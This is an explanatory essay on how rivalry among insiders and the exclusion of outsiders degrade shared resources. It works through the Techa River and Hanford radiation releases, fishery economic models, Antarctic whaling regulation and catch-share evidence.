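# How rivalry among states, firms and AI systems degrades shared resources that no competitor represents

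## What an unrepresented commons is

An unrepresented commons is a shared resource whose damage falls mainly on people or creatures with no say in its use. The Techa River in the southern Urals became one in 1949, when the Mayak plant, which made plutonium for Soviet nuclear weapons, began discharging radioactive waste into it. Standring, Dowdall and Strand (2009), in *Overview of Dose Assessment Developments and the Health of Riverside Residents*, count 41 villages with 23,500 inhabitants downstream and date the first bans on using the water to 1951. By November of that year, Mayak had already released about 98 percent of the radioactivity it would discharge into the river by 1956.

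A commons, in ordinary use, is a resource that many parties use or depend on and that one party's use can deplete or spoil for the rest. Fishing grounds, rivers and the atmosphere are examples. An insider is a party that competes for the resource or votes on its use. An outsider depends on the resource but does neither. Animals and people not yet born are outsiders. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. If a villager falls ill from drinking Techa River water contaminated by plutonium production, the illness is an externality of that production.

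It is not always obvious who counts as an outsider. The towns near Hanford, the American plutonium factory on the Columbia River in Washington State, depended on the plant for their livelihood, and their residents had the vote. But Hanford's officials kept the contamination secret, as the US Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) found when it reviewed the records decades later. The residents could not vote on discharges they had never heard of, so in practice they were outsiders.

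Open access is a condition in which anyone may harvest a resource and no one can exclude others. A commons can be ruined without open access, as the Techa was, though people often assume otherwise. The Soviet authorities ran the plant and could also keep villagers away from the water, which they began to do in 1951. That made them close to a sole owner, a single party that controls all use of a resource, which is the opposite of open access.

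### Rivalry and exclusion

Two failures can ruin a commons. Rivalry makes each insider ignore the harm it does to other insiders. A captain who leaves a fish in the sea mostly leaves it for competing boats, so he takes it. Exclusion makes all insiders ignore the harm to outsiders, however well the insiders cooperate. The two failures often occur together, but they need different remedies, as a small calculation shows.

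Suppose *n* factories discharge waste into one lake. A factory that discharges *x* units earns *bx* − *x*²/2, so its first units are worth about *b* each and later ones less. The factories also draw water from the lake, so the total discharge *X* costs them *sX* in extra treatment, which they share equally. People downstream bear a further cost of *dX* and have no representative at any meeting of the factories.

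A factory that decides for itself compares the gain from one more unit, *b* − *x*, with its own share of the treatment bill, *s*/*n*. It stops where the two are equal, at *x* = *b* − *s*/*n*. Factories that decide together count the whole of *s* and stop at *b* − *s*. An account that includes the people downstream stops at *b* − *s* − *d*. With *b* = 10, *s* = 4, *d* = 5 and four factories, the numbers are these:

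| How the factories decide | Discharge per factory | Net gain per factory | Cost to outsiders | Net result for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each for itself | 9 | 13.5 | 180 | −126 |
| By agreement, for the factories' joint benefit | 6 | 18 | 120 | −48 |
| Counting outsiders too | 1 | 5.5 | 20 | +2 |

Each rival factory discharges 8 units more than the full account allows. Rivalry explains 3 of those units and exclusion explains 5. More competitors would increase the rivalry part slightly (it approaches 4 as *n* grows) and leave the exclusion part unchanged. A sole owner of all four factories would discharge 6 units from each, the same as four factories with a good agreement.

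So an agreement among rivals, or a single owner, fixes only the damage from rivalry. If the factories all cut their discharge from 9 to 6, each earns an extra 4.5, so they have a reason to negotiate without outside pressure. Cutting from 6 to 1 costs each factory 12.5, so they will not do it for their own benefit. Unless the owners happen to care about the people downstream, somebody has to make them count *d*, through a tax, a lawsuit or a vote. A tax of 5 a unit without an agreement also falls short, because each factory still ignores most of the harm it does to the others and discharges 4.

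The factories' agreement cuts the damage to the outsiders in the table from 180 to 120, but only because the factories suffer from the same pollution. If the factories drew their water from somewhere else, *s* would be zero, each factory would discharge 10 units with or without an agreement, and the damage to the outsiders would be 200 either way. How much an agreement among insiders helps everyone else therefore depends on how much of the damage the two groups share, and there is no general reason to expect that they share much of it.

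The calculation assumes that costs rise in a straight line, whereas models of fish and whale stocks also include the population's growth, which can turn overuse into collapse. It also holds *b* fixed, but in an arms race *b* changes, because a government that fears its rival's bombs puts a higher value on its own plutonium. If fear raises *b* from 10 to 12, even a sole owner of the lake goes from 6 units per factory to 8, and the cost to outsiders rises from 120 to 160. Rivalry can thus harm a river even when only one of the rivals has plants on it. In that case, an agreement about the river would help little. The rivals would need an agreement about the weapons, and it would still leave out *d*.

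### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's correction

Garrett Hardin, a biologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave the rivalry half of this argument its famous form in his 1968 essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". He pictured a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps nearly the whole gain, while all the herdsmen share the cost of overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails. (In the notation above, each herdsman counts *s*/*n* where he should count *s*.) Hardin's main subject was population growth, and he wanted governments to limit births. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, note that economists already knew the logic and that one of them had applied it to fisheries in 1954. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 economics Nobel, raised the more damaging objection that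 Hardin had described open access and assumed every commons worked that way. As Ostrom (2009) explains in *Beyond Markets and States*, a resource of this kind may belong to a government, to private owners, to a community or to nobody, and communities that own one often restrict who may use it and how much they may take. Frischmann and colleagues go further and call it a category error to use "commons" for the resource, since they reserve the word for a community's rules for sharing it. Hardin (1998), in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons*, conceded the main point, writing that his essay's weightiest mistake was omitting the adjective "unmanaged".

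The correction rests on evidence from the field and the laboratory. Ostrom's colleagues coded existing studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers and found that 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, while only 11 had no organisation of any kind. In a laboratory experiment, Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave eight people tokens to divide between a market with a fixed return and a common pool whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Game theory predicts that selfish players will put a total of 64 tokens into the pool, although the group would earn considerably more with 36. Players who could not talk did even worse than predicted. When players could talk face to face between rounds, they overharvested less and earned more, though nothing bound them to keep their promises.

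This is good evidence that people can often overcome rivalry, sometimes with little effort. But Ostrom acknowledged that where users are strangers who cannot communicate well enough to build agreements and sanctions, their behaviour comes much closer to the pessimistic prediction. Ostrom's *Reformulating the Commons* sets out the standard theory of an open-access fishery, which assumes such users. In this theory, each fisherman counts his own costs and revenues and ignores what his catch does to other fishermen and to future stocks.

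The token game is also limited as evidence about an unrepresented commons, because everyone it could hurt was playing it. The same is true of Hardin's pasture, where the herdsmen who ruin the grass lose their own living. Neither case includes an outsider, so neither shows whether people who have learned to cooperate with one another will also avoid harming a third party. The calculation above suggests that they mostly won't, unless avoiding that harm happens to serve their own interests.

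### How to tell whether rivalry did the damage

A river can be poisoned without rivalry, so the poisoning alone is not evidence that rivalry did harm. Factories discharge more waste as an economy grows, whoever owns them. Managers who do not know that a discharge is dangerous will make it with or without a competitor, and an insider with no rival may still dump its waste on outsiders. In the example, the historian can see the 9 but has to estimate the 6, which is what would have happened without rivalry.

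One way to estimate the effect of rivalry is to compare cases with more and less of it, such as a fishery before and after its fleets agree on a quota, or a stretch of coast with many owners and a stretch with one. The comparison is reliable only to the extent that the cases are otherwise alike, which they were not at Hanford. According to ACHRE, the plant released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine between 1944 and 1947 (the curie is a unit of radioactivity). By 1949 daily emissions had fallen to a thousandth of their wartime peak. An advisory panel of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the plant in 1947, had concluded that "the degree of risk justified in wartime is no longer appropriate", which suggests that wartime urgency had pushed emissions up. But over the same years Hanford's staff learned more about how iodine gets into food, let the fuel cool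 for longer before dissolving it, and began to fit scrubbers and filters. The drop alone cannot show how much was due to these changes and how much to the end of wartime urgency. It also came while rivalry with the Soviet Union was getting worse, so emissions did not simply rise and fall with rivalry.

The other way is to find a decision that the records tie to a rival. The Green Run at Hanford is a clear example. In September 1949 American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet nuclear test, and the Air Force wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium plants by the gases they gave off. On December 3, to make a plume worth tracking, Hanford workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, when 90 to 100 had become common, and left the scrubbers off. The stack released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131. The planning papers record the Air Force's motive, and it is hard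 to see why anyone would have run the experiment without a Soviet bomb programme to spy on.

Even so, the Green Run establishes less than one might hope. ACHRE judged its effects on public health to be quite limited, and its 8,000 curies were a little over 1 percent of what the plant had released by the end of 1947, so the clearest documents cover only a small part of the harm. Ignorance also contributed to the decision. In 1949 nobody knew that people take in most of their radioactive iodine through milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Jack Healy, the Hanford scientist who gave the final go-ahead, later suggested that the plant's manager would have objected strongly if he had known this.

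A single document can also reflect mixed motives. In 1954 Hanford's manager warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to public fishing. Officials withheld the figures on contaminated fish for many years, partly because a foreign government might have used them to work out the plant's plutonium output and partly because they feared the public reaction. Only the first reason depends on having a rival, since a chemical company with no enemies abroad could also fear the public reaction.

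Records of this kind tend to become public late, because the rivalry that would explain a decision is also a reason to classify it. Mark Goodman, who studied the government's intentional releases, wrote that the Green Run stayed secret until 1986 and that officials acknowledged its intelligence purpose only in 1993. *Radiation studies in the Southern Urals* (Rühm, Wojcik and Friedl, 2025) reports that information about the Techa reached the public only as the Cold War ended. Missing records are therefore only weak evidence that rivalry played no part, and they are no evidence that it did. The dates of the Techa discharges fit a race for the bomb, but they fit poor waste handling at a new plant equally well. Distinguishing between these explanations would require the planners' own papers or a comparison with a similar plant under less pressure.

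## Why open access runs down a fish or whale stock

For a fish or whale stock, economists can calculate what a sole owner would have taken, a comparison that the Techa records lack. The standard model grew out of a 1951 survey of Prince Edward Island's fisheries, including lobster, by H. Scott Gordon, an economist at Carleton in Ottawa, for a Canadian government board. Lobster landings had not risen in years, although the number of traps and fishermen had grown substantially, and the fishermen earned little. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) traced such overfishing to the lack of an owner. A fishing ground can yield a rent, meaning income beyond what the boats and labour cost, but where anyone may fish, newcomers keep arriving until the rent is gone. The Danish economist Jens Warming had raised the problem in 1911 (Coelho 2011, *"On Rents of Fishing Grounds"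 Revisited*).

### The Gordon-Schaefer model

A stock of *N* animals grows by *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) a year, where *K* is the number the sea can support and *r* is the growth rate when animals are few. Growth is slow when there are few parents or when the sea is nearly full. It peaks at *N* = *K*/2, where it equals *rK*/4. That peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the largest harvest the stock can replace every year. For a whale population with *r* = 0.05 and *K* = 100,000, it is 1,250 whales a year from a stock of 50,000. A fleet that takes more than 1,250 every year will eventually run out of whales, however many there were at the start.

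The yearly harvest is *qEN*, where *N* is the stock, *E* is the number of boats and *q* is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. Suppose a boat catches one of every 2,000 whales each year, a whale sells for *p* = $10,000, and a boat costs *c* = $50,000 a year, including a normal wage and return. The stock settles where harvest equals growth, in this case at 100,000 − 1,000*E* whales, so each extra boat lowers the long-run stock by 1,000.

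A boat earns *pqN* a year. It makes a profit when that exceeds *c*, which means *N* must be above *c*/(*pq*), or 10,000 whales in this example. Under open access, more boats join while the stock is above that level and some leave when it is below, so the stock ends up there.

| Fleet | Boats | Whales in the sea | Yearly catch | Catch per boat | Yearly profit (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
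| Most profitable | 45 | 55,000 | 1,238 | 27.5 | 10.1 |
| Maximum sustainable yield | 50 | 50,000 | 1,250 | 25 | 10.0 |
| Open access | 90 | 10,000 | 450 | 5 | 0 |

The fleet grows past 45 boats because the owner of a 46th makes a profit of 220,000 dollars a year once the stock has adjusted. Each of the other 45 boats catches half a whale less and loses 5,000 dollars, or 225,000 in all. The fleet as a whole is 5,000 dollars a year worse off, but the newcomer doesn't have to compensate the others. Boats keep joining for the same reason until there are 90, though each newcomer gains less than the one before and causes the fleet a larger loss.

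Open access therefore draws in twice as many boats as the owner would want, and together they catch little more than a third as many whales as the owner's fleet would. A higher price makes this worse. At 20,000 dollars a whale, boats would keep entering until only 5,000 whales remained, and the yearly catch would fall to about 238. Better boats, which raise *q*, have the same effect. Even if all hunting stopped, a stock of 10,000 would take about 44 years to get back to 50,000.

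The idea that more boats can catch fewer whales comes from biology. Parent, Mouysset and colleagues (2024), in *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics*, went through the letters of Gordon and the American biologist Milner Schaefer. They found that Gordon first made up a simpler equation, in which the stock falls in a straight line as the catch rises, and that Schaefer replaced it with a growth curve in 1957. Textbooks often reverse the order and credit Gordon with adding economics to Schaefer's growth equation. In Gordon's version, extra boats waste money but always add something to the total catch.

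Gordon also complained that fishery biologists ignored the cost of fishing. Many international fisheries agreements of the 1950s aimed for maximum sustainable yield, but that isn't the most profitable target in the table. The last five boats needed to reach that yield add about 12 whales to the yearly catch, worth roughly $125,000, but cost $250,000.

### When a sole owner destroys the stock

Colin Clark, a mathematician at the University of British Columbia, showed in 1973 that even an owner might kill all the whales. The table treats a dollar in thirty years as equal to a dollar today, but an owner who can invest money elsewhere will value the later dollar less. The discount rate δ measures how fast the value of future income shrinks for that owner.

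Suppose that catching whales costs almost nothing and that the discount rate δ is 5 percent. An owner with 50,000 whales can take 1,250 a year forever. That brings in 12.5 million dollars a year, which is worth 250 million today. Killing all 50,000 at once brings in 500 million.

The owner's best policy is usually somewhere between these two. Each extra whale left in the sea adds *r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*) whales to next year's growth, and this return rises as the stock shrinks. The owner therefore sells whales until the return reaches the discount rate δ, which leaves a stock of (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*). With the numbers above, an owner keeps 40,000 whales at a discount rate of 1 percent, 20,000 at 3 percent and none at 5 percent. The return cannot exceed *r*, so the owner keeps no whales once δ reaches *r*. Slow breeders are in danger because their *r* is low. If the population could grow by 50 percent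 a year, an owner with the same 5 percent discount rate would keep 45,000.

Clark's result in this simple form assumes that the price stays the same however many whales are sold at once. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, let the net benefit from another unit of harvest vary with the size of the harvest. They found that extinction is still profitable when the interest rate exceeds the species' growth potential, but only if the stock is small to begin with. Some species also have a minimum viable population, below which they die out even if left alone. Cropper, in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, showed that for these species a small enough initial stock makes extinction the profitable choice at any discount rate, so even a patient owner may wipe out a depleted stock.

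### When the rivals are few

The open-access model assumes that an unlimited number of newcomers can enter the fishery, but many fishing disputes involve only a few states. Levhari and Mirman's *The Great Fish War* (1980) models two countries that fish the same stock. The solution for any number of countries is now standard, and *Learning Parametric Closed-Loop Policies for Markov Potential Games* (2018) presents it as a worked example.

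The stock is 1 when nobody fishes. Each year the countries take their catches, and next year's stock is the remainder raised to the power α. With α = 0.5, a remainder of 0.25 grows back to 0.5. Each country values a catch at its logarithm, so doubling a small catch is worth as much as doubling a large one. It multiplies the value of next year's catch by a discount factor β, here 0.9.

Under these assumptions each country does best to stop fishing when the remainder equals αβ/(1 − αβ) times its own catch, which is about 0.82 times. That ratio does not depend on the number of rivals. A sole owner leaves 0.82 tonnes in the sea for every tonne anyone catches. With five countries, each still leaves 0.82 tonnes for every tonne of its own, but these are the same 0.82 tonnes, and the other four countries have taken a tonne each as well. In general, *n* rivals leave the fraction αβ/(*n* − (*n* − 1)αβ)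 of the stock. With these values of α and β, the long-run results are:

| Countries | Stock | Total yearly catch | Catch per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Even two rivals harm the stock considerably. With five, each gets about half of what they would if they split a sole owner's catch equally. Rivalry also does harm in other models with many players. In *Spatial ecology, optimal control and game theoretical fishing problems* (2022), where the fish are spread over an area, the total catch can fall towards zero as the number of players rises. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (2026), however, the players always stop short of destroying the resource.

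In Levhari and Mirman's model, countries look only at the current stock when they decide how much to catch, so none of them can punish another for overfishing last year. Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, let the same countries respond to past behaviour and worked out when this can support an efficient outcome. But Hannesson (1997), in *Fishing as a Supergame*, found that for highly mobile fish and reasonable discount rates, the threat of punishment can sustain cooperation only in a fairly small group. Levhari and Mirman's model is therefore a better guide to rivals who cannot make or enforce a bargain than to a few neighbours who meet every year.

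The model also assumes that small stocks regrow unrealistically fast. A remaining stock of 0.0001 grows to 0.01 in one year, a hundredfold increase that no whale population could manage. The growth formula also makes extinction impossible.

### When scarce animals are expensive to catch

Fishing costs nothing in Levhari and Mirman's model or in the simple case of Clark's. In the Gordon-Schaefer model, boats have to search, so a whale costs more to catch when fewer are left. The cost per whale is *c*/(*qN*), which is $1,000 when there are 100,000 whales, $10,000 when there are 10,000 and $100,000 when there are 1,000.

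Search costs rule out extinction in the whale example. At a discount rate of 5 percent, an owner who faces these costs keeps 25,000 whales instead of none. Even an owner who cares only about this season stops at 10,000, the open-access level, because below it a whale costs more to catch than it sells for. Search costs also limit the damage that rivals can do. If one, two or five companies each choose the fleet that gives them the largest lasting profit, the stock settles at 55,000, 40,000 or 25,000 respectively. As more companies join, it approaches 10,000, whereas it would approach zero if catching whales cost nothing. Competing companies still overfish and lose profit as a result.

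In *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, Sinn (1982) disputed a model by the economist Vernon Smith in which an owner would let a slow-growing species die out. In Smith's model, doubling both the boats and the fish only doubles the catch. Sinn objected that the ocean stays the same size, so each boat would meet twice as many fish and the catch should more than double. If that is right, and if the catch per boat falls towards zero as the stock does, an owner would never profit from letting the species die out.

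Economists disagree about whether maximising profit would conserve a stock, and the answer depends on the fishery. Grafton and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2007 that in practice the most profitable stock is larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield, even at high discount rates. Clark and his colleagues replied that in any fishery where doubling both boats and fish no more than doubles the catch, extinction can be profitable for some prices, costs and discount rates. Grafton's group had estimated that doubling both would exactly double the catch in one of its fisheries. Allen and Keay (2004), in *Saving the Whales*, calculated that rules designed only to maximise the early Dutch whaling industry's profit could have saved the eastern Arctic bowhead, which suggests that the pursuit of profit was not enough by itself to explain why whalers wiped out that population.

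The cost of searching does little to protect animals when the last ones are easy to find. Sinn's example is the Peruvian anchovy, which gathers in schools, so a boat may keep making good catches until the stock is gone. Smith (1975), in *The Primitive Hunter Culture, Pleistocene Extinction, and the Rise of Agriculture*, gave a similar explanation for the loss of the mammoth and the mastodon: they lived in herds that were easy to hunt, each kill was valuable, and they bred slowly.

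A minimum viable population also removes the protection. In *Open Access and Extinction*, Berck (1979) argues that the outcome depends on whether this minimum is above or below the smallest population worth exploiting. Suppose whales could not find enough mates once there were fewer than 12,000. The fleet in the example would still make money at 12,000, so it would push the population below that number, and the whales would die out even though hunting the last one would never have been worthwhile.

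The figure of 10,000 also depends on boats being able to leave the hunt as easily as they joined it. If half of a boat's yearly cost is the price of the vessel, and the vessel has no other use, its owner will keep hunting as long as the catch covers the other half. The existing fleet could then take the stock down towards 5,000 before any owner had a reason to stop.

### Whose gains the models count

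These models all count only what the harvesters gain and leave out everyone else, including the whales. Even maximum sustainable yield, which sounds like a conservation target, counts only the catch. The target is half the unharvested population because a population of that size replaces dead whales fastest. When a sole owner takes over from an open-access fleet, the stock rises from 10,000 to 55,000. Outsiders may benefit, but only because the larger stock is more profitable, giving the owner a bigger catch with half as many boats.

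Clark's calculation leaves out existence value, the economists' term for the worth people place on a species' survival apart from any use of it. If the public valued each living whale at 200 dollars a year, or 2 percent of its market price, a manager who counted this would add 2 percentage points to the annual return on every whale left in the sea. If catching whales cost nothing and the discount rate were 5 percent, the best stock would then be 20,000 whales instead of none. A private owner with the same discount rate would still sell them all unless someone paid the owner the 200 dollars a year for each whale.

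## What competing fleets did to whales and shared fisheries

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) reports that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century, more than two million of them in the Southern Hemisphere. Fin whales (874,068) and sperm whales (761,523) made up over half of the worldwide total. The Antarctic hunt is a good test of the open-access theory because several countries pursued the same whales there and repeatedly tried to limit the catch.

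### How the Antarctic became open to everyone

Britain could restrict access to early Antarctic whaling because whalers needed harbours and fresh water, and the best ones were on South Georgia and other islands it controlled. In *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere*, the marine biologist Sidney Holt describes how Britain limited the number of shore stations and catcher boats, banned the killing of calves and their mothers, and made companies process the whole carcass.

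In the mid-1920s, Norwegian companies escaped the British licences by starting to use factory ships with a ramp in the stern. Crews could haul a whale up the ramp and process it far from any harbour. In the 1927/28 season, a fleet of 17 factory ships and 61 catcher boats killed 14,000 whales in the Antarctic. Three years later, 41 factory ships and 200 catchers killed more than 40,000.

So much whale oil reached the market that the price collapsed, and the Norwegian fleets stayed at home for the 1931/32 season. The companies then agreed on a tradable quota for each expedition, so owners of newer ships could pay owners of older ones to stop whaling. The first two agreements cut the catch by about a third from its peak. The companies limited the catch mainly to raise the price of oil, but this also benefited the whales.

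The arrangement lasted two seasons. Unilever, which produced whale oil and dominated the market for it, broke away from the second agreement, and Germany and Japan began sending their own fleets. Norway and Britain tried to keep them out. At one point they planned to sell Germany all the oil it needed for several years, at a price tied to that of vegetable oil. The plan failed, and in 1937/38 the fleets killed 46,000 whales.

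### One quota for every species

The companies had counted their quotas in "blue whale units", and governments kept the measure until the early 1970s. One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, since these numbers of whales yielded roughly the same amount of oil.

At a conference in 1944, governments set a limit of 16,000 units for the Antarctic season. Norway had proposed that number, while the United States wanted 15,000 and Britain 20,000. According to Holt, the scientists behind the limit did not know how many whales there were. They reasoned that 16,000 was half the 1937/38 catch and that stocks had probably grown during the war. The Norwegian delegate later admitted that the figure was "just a bit too much".

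Fifteen countries signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in Washington in 1946, and the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which administers it, first met in 1949. The convention's stated aim was to conserve whales so that the industry could develop in an orderly way. Whaling states could easily block or escape limits on their catch, because a binding decision needed three-quarters of the votes and any member could exempt itself by objecting within 90 days. The convention also barred the commission from dividing the catch among countries, because newcomers feared that the established whaling nations would keep it all.

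All the fleets therefore shared one catch limit, and the season ended when their combined catch reached it. Ivashchenko and Clapham report in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that members of the commission called the resulting race the "Whaling Olympics".

A race to fill the catch limit wastes money but doesn't harm the stock if the limit is low enough. The race also made the limit harder to lower, because companies bought bigger and faster boats to win a larger share and then needed a large catch to pay for them. In 1954 the commission's scientists recommended cutting the limit from 15,500 units to 14,500, and the members could not agree even on 15,000. They accepted 15,000 the next year, but several whaling nations fought a cut to 14,500.

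The blue whale unit did more direct damage. It measured whales by their oil, regardless of scarcity, so killing one of the last blue whales used no more quota than killing two of the more common fin whales, and took one chase instead of two. In the previous section's one-species model, the fleet stops hunting before the last whales are gone because finding them costs too much. In the Antarctic, revenue from fin whales covered the cost of the voyage, so crews could keep killing any blue whales they met long after there were too few to support a fleet.

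*Did regulation save the whales?* (Schneider and Pearce, 2005) shows that the catch of each species rose, peaked and fell, broadly in order of size, beginning with the blue whale. Whalers did not turn to the minke, the smallest, until 1971. The total catch concealed these declines for decades. Blue whales supplied more than 80 percent of Antarctic production around 1930, yet the worldwide catch of all species did not peak until 1961/62, at 66,026 whales.

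In 1956 the commission began to discuss separate limits for each species. Norway and the Netherlands opposed them, and members did not adopt them until 1971 for the North Pacific and 1972 for the Antarctic. Ivashchenko and Clapham quote Holt, who advised the commission, saying that the argument was won "when there were hardly any 'BWUs' [blue whale units] left in the ocean".

### Dividing the catch

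In 1958 the five countries that hunted in the Antarctic began to negotiate national shares outside the commission. A country with a guaranteed share has no reason to race for it, so the factory owners in the first section would want this sort of bargain. The countries still took until 1962 to agree. In the meantime, Norway and the Netherlands left the convention, each country set its own limit, and the fleets took 15,512 units in 1959/60, compared with the previous limit of 14,500.

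At one point the talks stalled because the Dutch wanted a bonus of 90 units and the others offered 80. The historians Tønnessen and Johnsen, whom Ivashchenko and Clapham cite, suspected that the Dutch wanted no agreement, so that their company could keep hunting without restrictions. The Netherlands eventually received 6 percent of the total, or 900 units, but its fleet caught only 457 in the first season under the agreement.

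Japan received 33 percent of the quota, Norway 32, the Soviet Union 20 and Britain 9. Japan then bought British, Norwegian and Dutch fleets, mainly for their quotas, and by 1964/65 it held 52 percent. The total limit fell only after three independent scientists, including Holt, produced the commission's first formal estimates of the whale stocks. It was cut to 9,000 units for 1963/64 and 4,500 for 1965/66.

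National shares divided the whale catch among countries without setting the total. The countries might have agreed on a lower total sooner if they had not spent four years negotiating the shares. They had known since before the war that blue and humpback whales were depleted, and for most of the 1950s their own scientists had told them that fin whales were being depleted too.

### Why the Soviet Union hid its catch

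The Soviet Union's agreed share of the Antarctic catch was 20 percent, but its fleets took almost 34 percent in 1962/63. It had been whaling illegally and in secret since 1948, and continued for about three decades in all. Ivashchenko and Clapham, who used declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers, put the total Soviet catch at 534,119 whales, of which 178,726 were left out of its reports to the commission. In the Antarctic, Soviet fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710. They killed about 25,000 of these in two seasons, from 1959 to 1961. Shore stations in Australia and New Zealand depended on the same humpbacks and soon had to close for lack of whales.

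The cause was how the Soviet state planned its economy. Planners in Moscow set each fleet an output target without considering how many whales there were. Crews who met the target earned a bonus of 25 to 60 percent of their salary, and the planners often made one year's result the next year's target. A crew that did well therefore had to at least match that result the following year, from a smaller stock. When legal whales ran short, the crews turned to undersized animals, nursing mothers and protected species.

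The fleets' own inspectors reported that in 1966 the *Dalniy Vostok* fleet killed 4,391 of its 6,006 whales illegally and still missed its target. Two years later the fleet received two telegrams at once, one from a deputy fisheries minister who called the illegal catches unacceptable and one from two officials who suggested adding 12,000 tons to its planned output. The captains tried to avoid nursing sperm whales and caught nothing for three days. Before the season ended they were killing nursing whales again, because they would otherwise have missed the target.

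Rivalry's role in this is less clear. When scientists asked questions, officials told them that capitalist fleets would kill any whale the Soviet Union spared, which is the standard reasoning under open access. Soviet fleets also competed with one another for awards. But even a sole owner can ruin a stock if it rewards output and ignores the stock's condition. The inspectors blamed the plan, which would have pushed crews to overhunt even if no other country had been whaling.

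Rivalry probably helped illegal whaling continue. Norwegian whalers suspected that the Soviet Union supported strict limits because only its competitors would obey them. Norway never made the accusation at the International Whaling Commission because it feared the Soviet Union would walk out. In 1954 Norway proposed putting foreign observers on factory ships, but the scheme did not start until 1972. The Soviet Union and Japan then placed observers on each other's ships. At least some of the Japanese observers knew of illegal catches and kept quiet, while Japan was buying Soviet whale meat.

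The unreported whales were about 6 percent of all whales killed during the century, and whalers openly reported the rest. The unreported hunting was disastrous for the humpbacks south of Australia and for the right whales of the eastern North Pacific, of which perhaps 30 remain.

### The vote to stop whaling

In 1972 a United Nations conference called for a ten-year halt to commercial whaling. The IWC, which then had 14 members, declined, arguing that it was more practical to manage each species and stock separately (Gambell 1992, *Whither Whaling?*).

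However, any country could join the commission, even if it had never hunted whales, and over the next ten years conservation groups encouraged non-whaling countries to join. In July 1982 the members voted 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to suspend commercial whaling from the 1985/86 Antarctic season. The proposal needed three-quarters of the votes cast, or 24 votes.

The commission had the same powers in 1982 as in 1972, but its membership had changed. Most of the new members had no whaling industry to protect, and many of their citizens placed what economists call an existence value on whales, meaning they wanted whales to live. Those citizens' governments now had votes on the commission. Whales still had no representation of their own, but they gained because enough governments happened to want what was good for them. Some of those governments thought whaling was wrong even where the stock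 could sustain it.

Countries outvoted on the moratorium could still exempt themselves by filing an objection, as Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union did. Peru and Japan later withdrew their objections, but Japan then killed thousands of whales under permits for scientific research. The International Court of Justice ruled against its Antarctic programme in 2014, and in 2019 Japan left the commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Norway still hunts minke whales under its objection. The commission's records show no blue or right whales caught since the moratorium took effect, according to Our World in Data (2026). This is weak evidence that the moratorium worked, because both species already had legal protection by the mid-1960s.

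Schneider and Pearce argue that whaling was ending anyway. The worldwide catch had been falling for two decades by 1982. After 1962 the reported Antarctic catch stayed below the quota, which suggests the commission was setting limits the fleets could no longer reach. Their statistical model of catches between the early 1950s and the 1970s included whale numbers, the price of whale oil and its substitutes, environmental activism, regulation and the incomes of whaling nations. Whale numbers and incomes explained most of the change in catches. Scarce whales cost more to catch, and people bought fewer whale products as they grew richer. Cheap vegetable and mineral oils also drew customers away, but they mattered less in the model, and regulation had very little effect.

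The comparison of catches with quotas relies on official statistics, which leave out whales that Soviet fleets caught but did not report. Even with these whales included, the 1962/63 catch was 12,844 units, below the limit of 15,000. In 1968/69, however, the fleets together probably exceeded the limit. Soviet fleets took 2,674 units that season against a quota of less than 1,000, which would put the total over the limit if Japan caught most of its own quota.

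Even so, there is strong evidence that the commission achieved little while whaling states ran it. We can infer much less about the moratorium from that evidence, because the model's data end before the vote. Scarcity also protects whales only until their stocks recover. Under open access, they then become worth hunting again, and Norway and Japan still find some whales worth hunting. The moratorium came too late to prevent the collapse, so its main effect, if it has had one, has been to stop fleets from returning as stocks grew, which no one can measure from the catches of the 1950s and 1960s.

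### Do more rivals mean fewer fish?

Whaling is a single case in which technology, prices and politics all changed at once, so the effect of rivalry is hard to isolate. Fisheries allow a wider comparison because some stocks stay within one country's waters and others cross several borders. In *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (2009), the economist Stephanie McWhinnie compared the condition of about 200 fish stocks around the world. After allowing for differences in biology and market value, she found that stocks shared by more countries were more likely to be overexploited, as Levhari and Mirman's model predicts. The study cannot rule out other explanations, however. Fish that cross borders are also harder to count, so a country might overfish them by mistake.

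In some fisheries, competing boats, companies or communities hold catch shares, which are rights to a fixed fraction of the total catch, much like those the 1962 agreement gave whaling nations. Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham examined 11,135 fisheries from 1950 to 2003 in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008). They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its earlier maximum. By 2003, the 121 fisheries with tradable catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as the rest.

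Critics have objected that a small catch does not always mean the fish are gone, since managers may have cut the quota to let them recover. They have also objected that governments did not choose fisheries for catch shares at random. Well-run fisheries in rich countries may have been more likely to adopt catch shares and less likely to collapse anyway. To correct for this, Costello and his colleagues compared fisheries within the same region or for similar species and still found a benefit, but such comparisons cannot account for everything that led governments to choose catch shares.

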